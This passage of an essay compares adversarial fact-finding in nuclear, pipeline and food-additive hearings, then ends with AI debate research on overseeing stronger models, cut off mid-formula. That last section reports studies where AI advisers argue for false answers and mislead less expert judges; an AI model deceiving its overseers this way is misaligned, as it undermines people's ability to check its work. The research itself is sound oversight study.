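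Cherry then asked whether any member of the task force could not personally support its official testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that if one variable in the programs were 20% lower, systems that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses put the uncertainty in measuring that variable at 20% or more. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed with Lauben about whether the criteria were cautious enough, but conceded to Cherry that Lauben understood the subject better than he did.

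This was probably the most useful exchange of the hearing. Lauben identified a specific defeater, said how large an error would have to be to matter, and compared that with the known uncertainty. The board could then use Hanauer's concession to judge how much weight to give his disagreement.

P. L. Rittenhouse, who had worked on the cancelled fuel-rod experiments, gave bland written testimony but sharply criticised the criteria in person. When Cherry asked him to support his claim that many colleagues shared his concerns, he read out 28 names. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the contractor in Idaho, testified that commission officials had inhibited open discussion in his laboratory's reports, partly to avoid questions from the public.

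Milton Shaw, the commission's head of reactor development, did badly in a different way, by not knowing the evidence. Ford asked him whether a heat-transfer formula in the criteria described steady conditions or rapidly changing ones, which matters because conditions change within seconds after a pipe breaks. Shaw could not say, nor could he recall reading the report the formula came from or name any document he had consulted for testimony he said he had written himself. The trade press thought the challengers had beaten him, but his ignorance did not show that the formula was inadequate.

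### Who already knew

Most of these doubts had reached senior officials before the hearing opened.

| Date | Who raised the doubt, and with whom | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 1971 | Rosen and Colmar, to the task force | The programs are not good enough to license reactors on |
| 17 June 1971 | The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to the commissioners | The criteria are "an interim solution only", and more experiments are necessary |
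| 6 December 1971 | William Cottrell, Oak Ridge's director of nuclear safety, to the commission's head of regulation | Oak Ridge is not certain that the criteria give reasonable assurance |
| 7 January 1972 | The advisory committee, to the commission's new chairman, James Schlesinger | The June comments still apply, but reactors can operate without undue risk |

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts whom the law required the commission to consult, made its comments in its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972). Schlesinger had therefore seen a written warning three weeks before the hearing. Yet in April 1972 Nucleonics Week, a trade paper, reported that he was upset to find the scientific basis of the criteria in doubt after his staff had assured him it was sound. He could plausibly have seen the warning and still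 been surprised, because the committee's letter ended by endorsing the criteria for the time being.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards refused to send members to testify. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), it told Schlesinger that its advice should reach the public only in written reports that represented a consensus. It did answer the challengers' written questions. Hanauer admitted under cross-examination that the three committee members who knew most about emergency cooling had been concerned about the criteria. A consensus letter is useful to a regulator who needs one answer, but it can hide disagreement by the members who know the subject best.

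By a strict test, the hearing discovered few technical flaws. Its main contribution was to show that doubts about emergency cooling were widespread among people who understood the subject, and that their superiors had edited some reports and stopped some of the work. Kendall testified that the laboratory experts knew more than he did, but that he could speak freely.

Cross-examination could bring out what these experts thought, but it could not protect them, and some suffered professionally for speaking. Rosen lost his post in early January 1972, shortly before the hearing opened, and moved to an advisory one. Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire lost his job after testifying and went to "program development". Officials denied that this was a reprisal, but the president of his company had warned that employees whose comments soured relations with the commission might not keep their positions.

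### A hundred degrees lower

The commissioners issued the final rule on 28 December 1973.

| Requirement | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final rule, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest calculated cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation of the cladding at any point | No separate limit | 17% of its thickness |
| Swelling and bursting of the cladding | No general requirement to include them | Calculations must include them wherever they are predicted |

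The limit on oxidation matters because zirconium becomes brittle as it reacts with hot steam and may break when cold water reaches it. The other criteria changed only slightly in wording. Operating plants had six months to submit new calculations and then had to run within the limits those calculations implied. The regulatory staff thought some plants might have to cut power by as much as 20%, though others doubted it. Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic because they did not supply the missing experiments.

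Some of the tightening would probably have happened without a hearing. In their concluding statement, the staff based both new numbers on embrittlement experiments and said that the move from a single temperature limit to a combination of limits was already foreseen in the 1971 policy. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had wanted more research from the start. Staff had separately restricted some reactors because of fuel densification, in which fuel pellets shrink and leave a gap that keeps heat in. According to the committee's *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973), these restrictions, combined with the interim criteria, had already led some licensed reactors to start at lower power.

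There is a stronger case for crediting the hearing with the requirement on swelling. The challengers had attacked the assumption that the core would keep its shape, Oak Ridge's researchers had supported them, and the commission had cancelled the relevant experiments. The commission later called this requirement the most important effect of its changes to the calculations. Three of the four manufacturers argued that the interim criteria were already too strict, so they were unlikely to have asked for the requirement.

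The staff's account also needs some caution, because they had spent a year defending the 1971 criteria and had reason to describe the changes as planned. They first outlined their revisions in October 1972, after months of questioning. The research probably determined the numbers, but the hearing made it harder to leave out results the commission already had.

The hearings also affected how reactor safety research was organised. In May 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, Schlesinger's successor, took responsibility for conventional reactor safety research away from Shaw's division. Shaw resigned at her demand a few weeks later. Primack and von Hippel attribute the reorganisation partly to the change of leadership and partly to pressure from the challengers and their allies.

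### Delay, lawyers and hardened positions

The final rule came 23 months after the hearing opened, a long time to leave a safety standard unsettled when the industry was building dozens of reactors. In autumn 1972, while the rule was still pending, the commission told local boards to disregard the emergency-cooling issue and go ahead with licensing 17 plants. The challengers felt betrayed because they had agreed to argue the issue nationally, and the commission was now licensing the designs under dispute.

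In 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued to stop the operation of twenty nuclear plants licensed under the interim criteria (*Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). The delay in setting a final rule also weakened the challengers' position, because every new plant made a strict rule more expensive to adopt.

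The staff complained that much of the transcript consisted of hostile questioning by the challengers. Lawyers on the other side also wasted time. Westinghouse's counsel said he would test Kendall's knowledge of 24 technical disciplines but reached only two. A lawyer can easily mistake a witness's embarrassment for a flaw in the engineering, as Shaw's testimony shows. Questioning worked better when it focused on who disagreed, what evidence they had and how large an error would have to be to matter. It worked partly because Ford had spent months preparing with scientists.

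The opposing parties still disagreed at the end of the hearing. The challengers argued that the commission had no basis for licensing any water-cooled reactor, while most manufacturers wanted weaker criteria. Only the staff had noticeably changed their position. The commissioners needed a record on which to decide, so the hearing could succeed without agreement, and they adopted most of what the staff now proposed.

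The challengers' conclusion was also stronger than their evidence. They had shown that the safety claim lacked proof, which is a reason for caution, but not that the cooling would fail. Leeper (1973) argued in *Physics Today* that computer simulations checked against various experiments gave adequate assurance. The commission's notice listed deliberately pessimistic assumptions in the final rule, including decay heat 20% above a proposed industry standard. The advisory committee thought some evidence would support less restrictive calculations, but wanted better proof before relaxing them.

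The board limited the argument to that one claim. It assumed that a pipe had broken and excluded the questions of how likely a break was and what might cause one. The staff defended the restriction as necessary to keep the hearing manageable, and it probably was. But with that restriction, even a complete victory for either side would not have settled whether reactors were safe.

### Contested hearings in 2026

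The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing in 1975, still holds contested hearings on individual applications, but Congress and the president have pressed it to speed them up. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the agency to complete hearings within defined periods, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). An executive order of May 2025 set a target of 12 to 18 months or less for licensing decisions, and the agency admits in *NRC Proposes Significantly Restructured Hearing Timeline to Minimize Delays* that its hearings have historically taken much longer.

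On 3 November 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a final rule on hearings that applies to proceedings announced from 3 December. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes three hearing tracks. The NRC expects to finish hearings on new reactors and most other applications in roughly 11 to 13.5 months, and the simplest in under six. Challengers must name the legal requirement behind each objection and say whether the application omits something or covers it inadequately. The agency dropped a proposal to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers.

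Hearings will also start sooner, as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an objection for argument. Under the old procedure, they began only after the agency's staff had finished their technical review. Matt Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, expects hearings to end no later than the review does, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Challengers may therefore have to question the applicant before the staff have finished their analysis, as objectors at Sizewell did.

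The changes to disclosure seem to hurt challengers more. NRC staff no longer have to compile a file of documents for each hearing, and the other participants can withhold nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications, as many already did. Rosen and Colmar's memorandum was an internal staff document about draft criteria. Challengers seeking a similar document today might have to request it separately or wait for an anonymous leak.

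Admission to the hearing also matters for later court challenges. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that only those admitted as parties to an NRC licensing proceeding may challenge the final licence, as Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025) explains. Submitting comments or writing to the agency is not enough.

The advisory committee may soon have a smaller role too. A rule published on 17 November 2026 would limit it mainly to reviews the NRC considers legally necessary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee would no longer review the agency's safety research every three years. Safety research was the subject of its 1971 warning to the commissioners. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

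## Paying the challengers: the Berger inquiry and Ontario's funding law

Canada has tried two ways of paying challengers. In the 1970s, the federal government funded groups at an inquiry into a northern gas pipeline, so there was already a precedent when the British government refused to fund the objectors at Sizewell B. From 1989 to 1996, the province of Ontario required applicants to fund their opponents.

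### The Berger inquiry's fund

Two groups of companies, Canadian Arctic Gas and Foothills, wanted to carry Arctic gas south through the Mackenzie Valley. Canadian Arctic Gas also planned to bring gas from Alaska across the northern Yukon, through the calving grounds of a herd of about 110,000 caribou. In March 1974 the government appointed Thomas Berger, a judge from British Columbia, to examine a pipeline's likely effects on the region and recommend conditions for building one. He could summon witnesses, order people to produce documents, and hire his own experts and lawyers.

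*Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland* (Berger, 1977) describes two sets of hearings. At the formal hearings, from March 1975 to November 1976, Berger heard 300 experts, and the participants cross-examined each other's witnesses. He also held hearings in all 35 communities in the region, where almost a thousand residents spoke.

Berger's terms of reference did not mention money for challengers. Valiante and Bogart (1993), in *Helping "Concerned Volunteers Working out of Their Kitchens"*, a law journal article on Canadian funding schemes, write that he interpreted the terms creatively and persuaded the federal government to pay. About C$1.7 million of the inquiry's C$4.8 million went to Indigenous organisations, an environmental group, northern municipalities and northern businesses. To qualify, a group had to meet five criteria:

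- It had a clear interest that someone should represent at the hearing.
- Representing that interest separately would make a necessary and substantial contribution.
- It had a record of concern for the interest.
- It could not afford to represent the interest adequately itself.
- It had a clear plan for the money and was organised well enough to account for it.

The third criterion made it hard to set up a group just to collect the money, and the last guarded against waste. Nearly every later Canadian scheme borrowed the list.

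The inquiry set these criteria itself, so Berger, who would weigh the evidence, had a say in who could afford to present it. He had some protection against the charge of favouritism because northern businesses also received money, and businessmen in Yellowknife told him they wanted the pipeline. The community hearings also gave him a check on the organisations he had funded. Indigenous organisations claimed to speak for Indigenous people, and the Territorial Council, which supported the pipeline, claimed to speak for all northerners, so Berger asked the residents directly.

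### What the funded groups added

The clearest contribution was a set of maps from the Indian Brotherhood of the Northwest Territories and two Inuit organisations, showing how their people used and occupied the land. The maps supported the groups' argument that the government should settle their land claims before anyone built a pipeline, so a pipeline company had little reason to produce them. Berger accepted the argument and recommended a ten-year delay in the Mackenzie Valley so that the government could settle the claims. He also recommended against any pipeline across the northern Yukon.

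Berger's engineering findings are harder to credit to the funding. The companies planned to chill the gas so that the buried pipe would not thaw the permafrost. But where the ground was not already frozen, the cold pipe would freeze it, and the ground could then swell and damage the pipe. Berger noticed that the companies kept making fundamental changes to their solution, and he thought the government could not reasonably give unqualified approval until they had a convincing one. The problem was a serious defeater for the design, but Berger had his own engineers and lawyers, whose final submission ran to more than 800 pages, and his summary does not credit any funded group with exposing it.

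The decision against the Yukon route might also have been the same without the fund. The National Energy Board, the federal energy regulator, reached similar conclusions in July 1977, as Berger noted in the second volume of his report. The government then agreed with the United States on a route along the Alaska Highway.

Berger wrote that the usefulness of the funding had been "amply demonstrated", though he was judging his own scheme. Critics replied that it brought no major new interests into the debate and that the amounts were too small. The funded environmental group nearly went bankrupt, and Arctic Gas had six lawyers while the Indian Brotherhood and the Metis Association shared one. Even if the critics are right about new interests, that may not matter much. The Indigenous organisations would have opposed the pipeline anyway, but without the funding they would have struggled to keep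 a lawyer through 20 months of hearings.

### Ontario makes the applicant pay

Some Canadian regulators could already order an applicant to pay a challenger's costs at the end of a hearing, but this did not help a group that needed to hire an engineer at the start. In 1985 an Ontario court ruled that the province's boards could not use this power to make applicants pay in advance, and for the next few years the government funded challengers case by case.

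Ian Scott, who had been Berger's counsel, was by then Ontario's attorney general, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research group, credits him with the law that followed. Ontario's *Intervenor Funding Project Act*, passed in 1988, applied to hearings on energy and the environment from April 1989. An award went through these steps:

1. The board decided who could take part in the hearing, told them they could apply for money, and paused until it had an answer on every application.
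2. The chair appointed a funding panel, normally one member of the board, who could not decide anything else in the case.
3. The panel named the company or public body that would pay. It could choose anyone who stood to gain substantially from the decision, and a payer who objected could have a hearing.
4. The panel considered whether each issue affected the public interest and a significant part of the public. It then applied criteria much like Berger's, and also asked whether the group had looked for money elsewhere and tried to join forces with similar groups.
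5. The panel set the amount. It allowed private lawyers only the rate that legal aid paid, capped spending on experts and other expenses, and could reduce the award if it would cause the payer serious hardship.
6. The payer handed over the money on the panel's schedule. The board could inspect the group's books, and if the group broke the conditions without good reason, the board could make its directors and officers repay the money personally.

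The separate panel guarded against favouritism better than Berger had, because the people deciding the case had not chosen which challengers to fund. But the separation was incomplete, since the panel member was a colleague of the people hearing the case, and a group that later ran short of money had to ask the hearing board itself for more. Valiante and Bogart found few such requests in the first three years.

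The panel's order also made challengers less dependent on the applicant who paid them. The applicant could not choose a friendly group to fund or stop paying a troublesome one. It could still argue against an award before the panel, where it would probably learn which experts its opponents hoped to hire.

Ontario tried to discourage groups from dragging out hearings by paying their lawyers low fees at the start. The lawyers could recover the rest of their normal fees only through a costs award at the end, which depended on their contribution. The Ontario Energy Board, for example, reduced costs awards for irrelevant evidence, duplication and excessive cross-examination. This gave lawyers a reason to be useful, but it also made annoying the board risky.

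### The Ontario Hydro hearing

In the first three years, funding panels awarded C$25 million to 71 applicants in 22 hearings. One hearing accounted for C$23 million of that. In the others, awards ranged from C$600 to C$300,000 and averaged about C$50,000.

The expensive hearing concerned a plan by Ontario Hydro, the province's publicly owned electricity company, to build power stations over the next 25 years. Electricity Forum's *Ontario asked to turn down power expansion* reports that the company's president, Robert Franklin, said that unless the stations went ahead, shortages by the mid-1990s were a "certain, irrefutable fact". Two years later Ontario was in a recession and the company had surplus power. After presenting evidence for nearly two years, the company withdrew the plan in January 1993, and the board never made a finding.

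Probe International's *Reforming environmental assessments* (1993), a fundraising letter by the campaigner Lawrence Solomon, is the angriest account of what went wrong. He wrote that more than 100 parties had the right to cross-examine and that the process cost the public between C$100 million and C$200 million, about half of it before the hearing began. He claimed that the lawyers at some hearings could expect to share C$50,000 for every extra day. He also wrote that lawyers and consultants approached his foundation, suggested positions it might take, and offered to argue them for a fee.

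Solomon wanted fewer and smaller hearings, and his figures are rough. If they are right, payments to challengers made up 12% to 23% of the total cost. His story about the consultants is first-hand, though, and points to a weakness in the law. Groups had to show a record of concern for an interest, but a consultant could still give an established group arguments it had not thought of raising.

Valiante and Bogart, who reviewed the law for the Ontario government in 1992, judged it more favourably. They found overwhelming support for funding among the challengers, boards and applicants who responded, and said the available evidence did not support the complaints that funding caused delay and mainly benefited lawyers. They openly favoured funding, and the Ontario Hydro hearing was still going on when they reported. Both accounts may be accurate for different hearings, since C$23 million might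 pay people to argue for years and an award of C$50,000 does not.

The breadth of the hearing probably mattered more than the funding. A 25-year plan for a whole province gives every party something to dispute. Energy Probe, a sister group of Probe International, wanted to propose privatisation, and the board agreed to hear evidence on it even though it was not strictly an alternative to the plan. Electricity distributors challenged this decision, but the Ontario Divisional Court upheld it in *Municipal Electric Association v. Environmental Assessment Board* (1992). The American cooling hearings also took a long time, but the board there limited the parties to what would happen after a pipe broke.

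The recession explains why Ontario Hydro no longer needed the power stations, so the withdrawal of its plan is weak evidence that the paid challengers had exposed a bad forecast. Questioning may have contributed to the significant changes the company made to the plan before withdrawing it, but nobody can say how the board would have ruled.

### How the law ended, and what replaced it

The law was a pilot scheme. The government extended it for four years in 1992, and the government of Mike Harris, the new Conservative premier, let it expire on 1 April 1996. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives blames the Harris government's obsession with austerity. That explanation is partisan, but Valiante and Bogart had warned in 1993 that financial pressure might end the scheme. Applicants rather than the treasury paid for the awards, but some applicants were public bodies, by far the largest being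 Ontario Hydro. The law protected challengers from the applicant in each case, but it did not stop the government from ending the scheme.

Federal funds have usually been smaller. The federally funded case closest to a pure safety dispute was a review of the pesticide alachlor. The agriculture minister had banned it in 1985, and its manufacturer, Monsanto, wanted the decision reconsidered. The minister told the review board to fund groups that needed help, and a separate committee handled the applications. The limit was initially C$75,000 and rose to C$127,500. The committee held back half of each award, which caused difficulties for groups with bills to pay during the hearing. A committee member later said the money had been critical to effective participation.

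Interveners received less generous funding for a later Mackenzie Valley pipeline proposal than for the Berger inquiry. Government agencies gave 19 groups C$380,000, about a tenth of what 36 groups had requested (Park, *Interveners unhappy with Mackenzie funding*). Three environmental organisations asked jointly for almost C$80,000 and received C$15,000. One of them said this was not enough to review thousands of pages of technical material.

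The National Energy Board's funding for its hearing on the Trans Mountain oil pipeline had a similar problem. In 2014 the board increased the fund to about C$3 million, but 95 applicants asked for more than C$24 million. It offered 72 of them a total of C$3,085,370, or about C$43,000 each on average, according to the National Energy Board's *Allocation of Funds for Participation in the Public Hearing for Trans Mountain*. A fixed fund prevents another C$23 million hearing, but it also means that the more people object to a project, the less each has to spend on experts.

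The National Energy Board kept a version of Ontario's separate panel. For the earlier Vantage pipeline, an independent committee reviewed the funding applications and recommended awards, and the board's chief operating officer approved them, according to the board's *Allocation of Funds for Participation in the Public Hearing for Vantage Pipeline*. This separated funding from the hearing, but a senior official of the regulator still made the final decision on awards.

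### Why two advocates can cost less than one investigator

A government could avoid many of these problems by spending the money on one impartial investigator, as Kay wanted at Sizewell. The economics paper *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to hire two partisans instead. Its argument applies when the decision-maker cannot observe how hard investigators work and can pay them only according to the decision that follows.

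Suppose a regulator can tighten a safety limit, relax it or leave it alone. One search might find a good reason to tighten it, and a separate search might find a good reason to relax it. Each search costs $10,000 and has a 40% chance of success, whether or not the other succeeds. The regulator changes the limit if only one search succeeds. If both succeed, the reasons cancel out and the limit stays the same.

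The regulator offers a single investigator a bonus if the limit changes. It cannot offer one if the limit stays the same, because she could then earn it by doing nothing.

| What she does | Her costs | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No search | $0 | 0% |
| One search | $10,000 | 40% |
| Both searches | $20,000 | 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% |

The second search costs her another $10,000 but raises her chance of a bonus by only 8 percentage points, so it is worth doing only if the bonus is at least $10,000 ÷ 0.08 = $125,000. With a bonus of that size, the regulator should expect to pay 0.48 × $125,000 = $60,000 for $20,000 of work. If each search had a 50% chance of success, her chance of a bonus would be 50% whether she did one search or both, so the second would not be worth doing however large the bonus was.

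Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates and pays one if it tightens the limit and the other if it relaxes it. Each wins if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. A bonus of about $41,700 is enough to cover each advocate's costs, and the regulator would expect to pay about $20,000 in total. It gets both searches for a third of the price because neither advocate has to look for evidence that would cancel out their own.

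The example assumes that the single investigator commits to both searches in advance. If she can do them one at a time, the incentives are worse. She stops once she has found a reason to tighten the limit, because a second search can only lose her the bonus.

### When the argument fails

The result depends on paying for decisions instead of evidence. If the regulator could recognise a good reason and paid $25,000 for each one, a single investigator would do both searches for the same expected $20,000. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, allows payment for information and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. Neither result is very informative about a salaried official who cares about getting the answer right. Berger was a judge whose pay did not depend on whether Canada built a pipeline.

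Concealment is a problem with either arrangement. In the example, a single investigator who does both searches has a 16% chance of finding both reasons, and she could then hide one to collect her bonus. An advocate who finds evidence for the other side has the same temptation. The opponent can still look for that evidence, but this does not help much if it is a test record inside the applicant's company. In the American cooling hearings, the challengers learned about Rosen and Colmar's objections because they obtained the internal memoranda. Funding alone might have paid for a better physicist, but it would not have given them access to those memoranda.

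Unequal budgets can remove the benefit altogether. Suppose the advocate for a stricter limit cannot afford the $10,000 search, while the advocate for a looser one can. The regulator then has a 24% chance of leaving the limit alone when it should have tightened it, and a 16% chance of relaxing the limit when it should have left it alone. Its decision is therefore wrong 40% of the time, judged against the decision it would make if both sides searched. The model also assumes both searches cost the same, but in a hearing on a safety case, the applicant usually has most of the evidence before the challenger starts looking.

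Both Canadian schemes paid challengers in advance and offered no reward for winning. The money helped groups to search but gave them little extra reason to search hard. Their motivation had to come from what they already cared about, such as the land where they hunted. This makes the requirement for a record of concern more important, because a group hired only for the hearing would have little at stake in the outcome.

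## Scientists as judges: the American board of inquiry on aspartame, 1980

A barrister presided at Sizewell, and the regulator's employees presided at the American cooling hearings. Some American scientists wanted disinterested scientists to judge technical disputes instead. In 1980 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves food additives, came close to trying this in a dispute over the artificial sweetener aspartame.

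### The science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, first proposed what the press came to call a science court. Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz (1976) developed the proposal for a presidential advisory group in *The Science Court Experiment*. Scientists on opposite sides of a technical question would argue their cases and question each other. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but had taken no side in it, would then state the facts.

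Martin (1977), in *Proposed "Science Court"*, explains that the science court would neither decide nor recommend policy. Garfield, in *Contemplating a Science Court*, gives the example of President Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles. The court might judge whether the technology was feasible, but it would leave the moral and political questions to others.

Kantrowitz (1995), *The Separation of Facts and Values*, argues for this separation because officials who can both state the facts and choose the policy will be tempted to bend the facts. Kantrowitz proposed that any scientist who advises the public or officials on policy should be ready to answer questions in public from "expert adversaries". He also thought the most important facts to state were what science did not yet know.

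Many critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values. Vice President Al Gore's 1993 report on reforming government rejected the science court partly because defining the problem is often subjective and political. Kantrowitz replied that "you can better separate facts and values if you try", and asked whose values Gore's preferred science advisory boards would represent. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who favours a different kind of science court, agrees with Gore that people can't debate the science apart from its use. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she also calls Kantrowitz's version fairly elitist.

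Mazur (1981) notes in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* that a referee must get hostile opponents to agree on factual statements precise enough to test, but cannot punish a side that refuses to cooperate.

Kantrowitz's reply is a good answer to people who mix facts and values carelessly, but it doesn't deal with the problem of definition. Nobody can answer "Is aspartame safe?" without deciding how much doubt "safe" allows, even though the question looks factual.

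### Why the FDA called a board

The FDA approved aspartame, made by the drug company G. D. Searle, in July 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist who studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected because they feared that aspartame could cause brain damage in children. They gave up their right to a formal evidentiary hearing on condition that the FDA set up a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three scientists from outside the agency. The FDA had never used one before. The FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), the ruling that ended the case, gives this history.

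The board took more than five years to meet. An audit of Searle's animal research raised doubts about whether its data were authentic, so the FDA suspended aspartame's approval in December 1975. A group of university pathologists then checked 12 key studies, and the FDA checked three more. After more than two years, they concluded that the studies were genuine.

Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods each nominated scientists for the board. The acting commissioner chose Walle Nauta, a brain scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Peter Lampert, a pathologist at the University of California, San Diego; and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist at MIT. Letting the parties nominate judges gave each some reason to trust the panel, although two of the three parties thought aspartame was safe.

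The FDA asked the board:

- whether aspartame, alone or with the related substance glutamate, might contribute to brain damage, mental retardation or hormonal disorders;
- whether it might cause brain tumours in rats; and
- whether, given those answers, the FDA should allow it, and with what conditions and labels.

Olney had raised the possibility of tumours while the FDA was drafting the questions, and the commissioner at the time added it to the list although the bureau disagreed. Kantrowitz would have kept the last question from a science court because it asked the scientists to decide what the agency should do.

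### Three days of argument

The board held its hearing from 30 January to 1 February 1980. Olney presented most of the case against aspartame, while Searle and the bureau defended it. Turner spoke briefly. After the hearing the main parties filed written arguments, and the board issued its decision on 1 October.

The hearing lasted three days, compared with 125 for the cooling hearings. It was shorter partly because the questions were narrow and auditors had already spent years on the studies. But the board also saved time by refusing to examine how well Searle's laboratories had carried out the experiments, because it thought the auditors had already done so. The commissioner later pointed out that a genuine study can still be badly run, and the FDA's chief counsel had told Turner in 1977 that he could raise such questions at the hearing.

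One of Olney's consultants suspected that some of the control rats, which were supposed to receive no aspartame, had received it by mistake. When a Searle consultant asked for evidence, Olney's consultant could offer only an earlier commissioner's criticism of Searle's laboratories. The board's narrow view of its job made such suspicions harder to investigate. But the challengers also missed an opportunity to use the auditors' report, which described Searle's methods in more than 1,000 pages. The commissioner complained that Turner never cited it as evidence of bad practice.

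The board found aspartame safe with respect to brain damage. Aspartame contains phenylalanine, an amino acid that can cause mental retardation when its level in the blood stays very high. A dose equal to a heavy user's daily intake raised the level from 6 to 11 micromoles per decilitre, a normal level after a meal. The danger level is 100, or 50 in a pregnant woman because the placenta concentrates phenylalanine in the fetus. A 60 kg adult would have to swallow 600 aspartame tablets at one sitting to reach 50. The board found a similarly wide safety margin for aspartame's other amino acid, aspartic acid.

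The board's three scientists wrote, for comparison, that a quarter-pound hamburger contained 4,000 mg of phenylalanine, relying on one of Searle's witnesses. The commissioner later calculated about 1,150 mg. The error did not affect the board's conclusion, but it shows that even a panel of distinguished scientists needs someone to check its figures.

### Two readings of the same rats

The board would not approve aspartame without more animal tests, because it thought the existing ones had not ruled out brain tumours. In July 1981 the new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, accepted its findings on brain damage but overruled it on tumours and approved the sweetener.

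| Rat study | Tumours in treated rats | Tumours in control rats | The board's view | Hayes's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspartame from four weeks of age | 12 of 313 | 1 of 119 | Suggests a risk | No sign of a risk |
| Aspartame from before birth | 5 of about 155 | 4 of 115 | "Bizarre", so not usable | No sign of a risk |
| A breakdown product of aspartame | 3 of 198 | 2 of 123 | No difference | No sign of a risk |

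The board and Hayes disagreed mainly about how often this strain of rat develops brain tumours without aspartame. The board estimated about 0.7% from the published studies. If that is right, a group of 115 control rats would have four or more tumours only about 1% of the time, so the second study looks anomalous. Hayes gave more weight to the National Cancer Institute's figure of 2.2% for control rats from the same supplier. At that rate, four or more tumours would occur about a quarter of the time. The second study would then be usable, and it showed no increase in the treated rats.

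Hayes also rejected the board's view that higher doses in the first study seemed to produce more tumours. The bureau's tests for this pattern gave probabilities of 2% and 4% for the females, low enough to worry most statisticians. But the results depended heavily on one tumour in a rat that died at 12 weeks. Hayes agreed with the bureau that this tumour had probably begun before the rat ate any aspartame, and without it the probabilities rose to 13% and 15%. He also found that the board had wrongly put the deaths of two rats with tumours at 8 and 16 weeks, when they had lived to about 69 and 76 weeks. The parties would probably have caught this mistake if the board had shown them a draft.

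After the board reported, Searle submitted another study, a Japanese experiment on 860 rats of a different strain, which seemed to show no effect. Hayes cited it as extra support but admitted that neither the board nor the parties had commented on it. He said he would have reached the same conclusion without it.

### Who decides how much doubt is too much

The law required "reasonable certainty" among competent scientists that aspartame was harmless, and Searle had to prove it. Hayes thought Searle had done so, but he also wrote that no study or group of studies could establish the natural tumour rate. The board had also found the published figures hard to interpret and wanted Searle to do more tests. Hayes preferred to compare the treated rats with the controls in the same experiment and consider the question settled.

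The two sides disagreed about the science, but better science could not have settled how much doubt to accept. A board can report that the studies show no clear increase in tumours but cannot exclude a small one. American law left the commissioner to decide whether that was enough to allow the product to be sold to children.

Hayes's own staff were divided. UPI (1987) reports that three statisticians on his six-member review team thought Searle had not proved aspartame safe, and that one called the tumour data "worrisome" in an internal memo. *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, found no evidence that anyone had pressed Hayes to approve it. FDA's *Cyclamate, Commissioner's Decision* (1980) records that in September 1980, before Hayes took office, the agency refused cyclamate, another sweetener, under the same legal standard because its maker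 had not shown it to be safe. That refusal shows that the agency was willing to demand more tests, but it does not prove that Hayes was more lenient, because the evidence on the two sweeteners differed.

The FDA could have made the choice easier to see by omitting its last question. The board might then have given a range for the natural tumour rate and said how large an effect the studies could have missed. Hayes would have had to explain why he could accept that much doubt, instead of reworking the board's statistics to reach a different verdict.

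Later evidence on brain tumours has mostly supported Hayes. Lim and colleagues reported in 2006 that, among more than 470,000 older Americans, those who drank more aspartame had no higher rate of brain cancer. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", but on limited evidence about liver cancer, and a separate international committee left the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. These later findings don't show that the rat studies were sufficient evidence in 1981.

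### Two debaters or one adviser

Ministers and inspectors often have to judge disputes they could not settle themselves. AI researchers have studied a similar problem, because people may soon have to check the work of models with more expertise than they have. In their debate experiments, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less expert judge chooses between them. They usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

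The first language-model studies, from 2023 and 2024, generally found that debate worked better than a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises them and notes that many human judges went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger advisers also made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the advisers were right.

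*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. The judges gave an answer, questioned the AI models over three rounds and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Among sceptics, the advantage of debate was only 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

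An adviser who is wrong half the time is a harsh model of a real expert, but the study's figures allow a rough correction. Judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If the adviser is right with probability p, their accuracy is:

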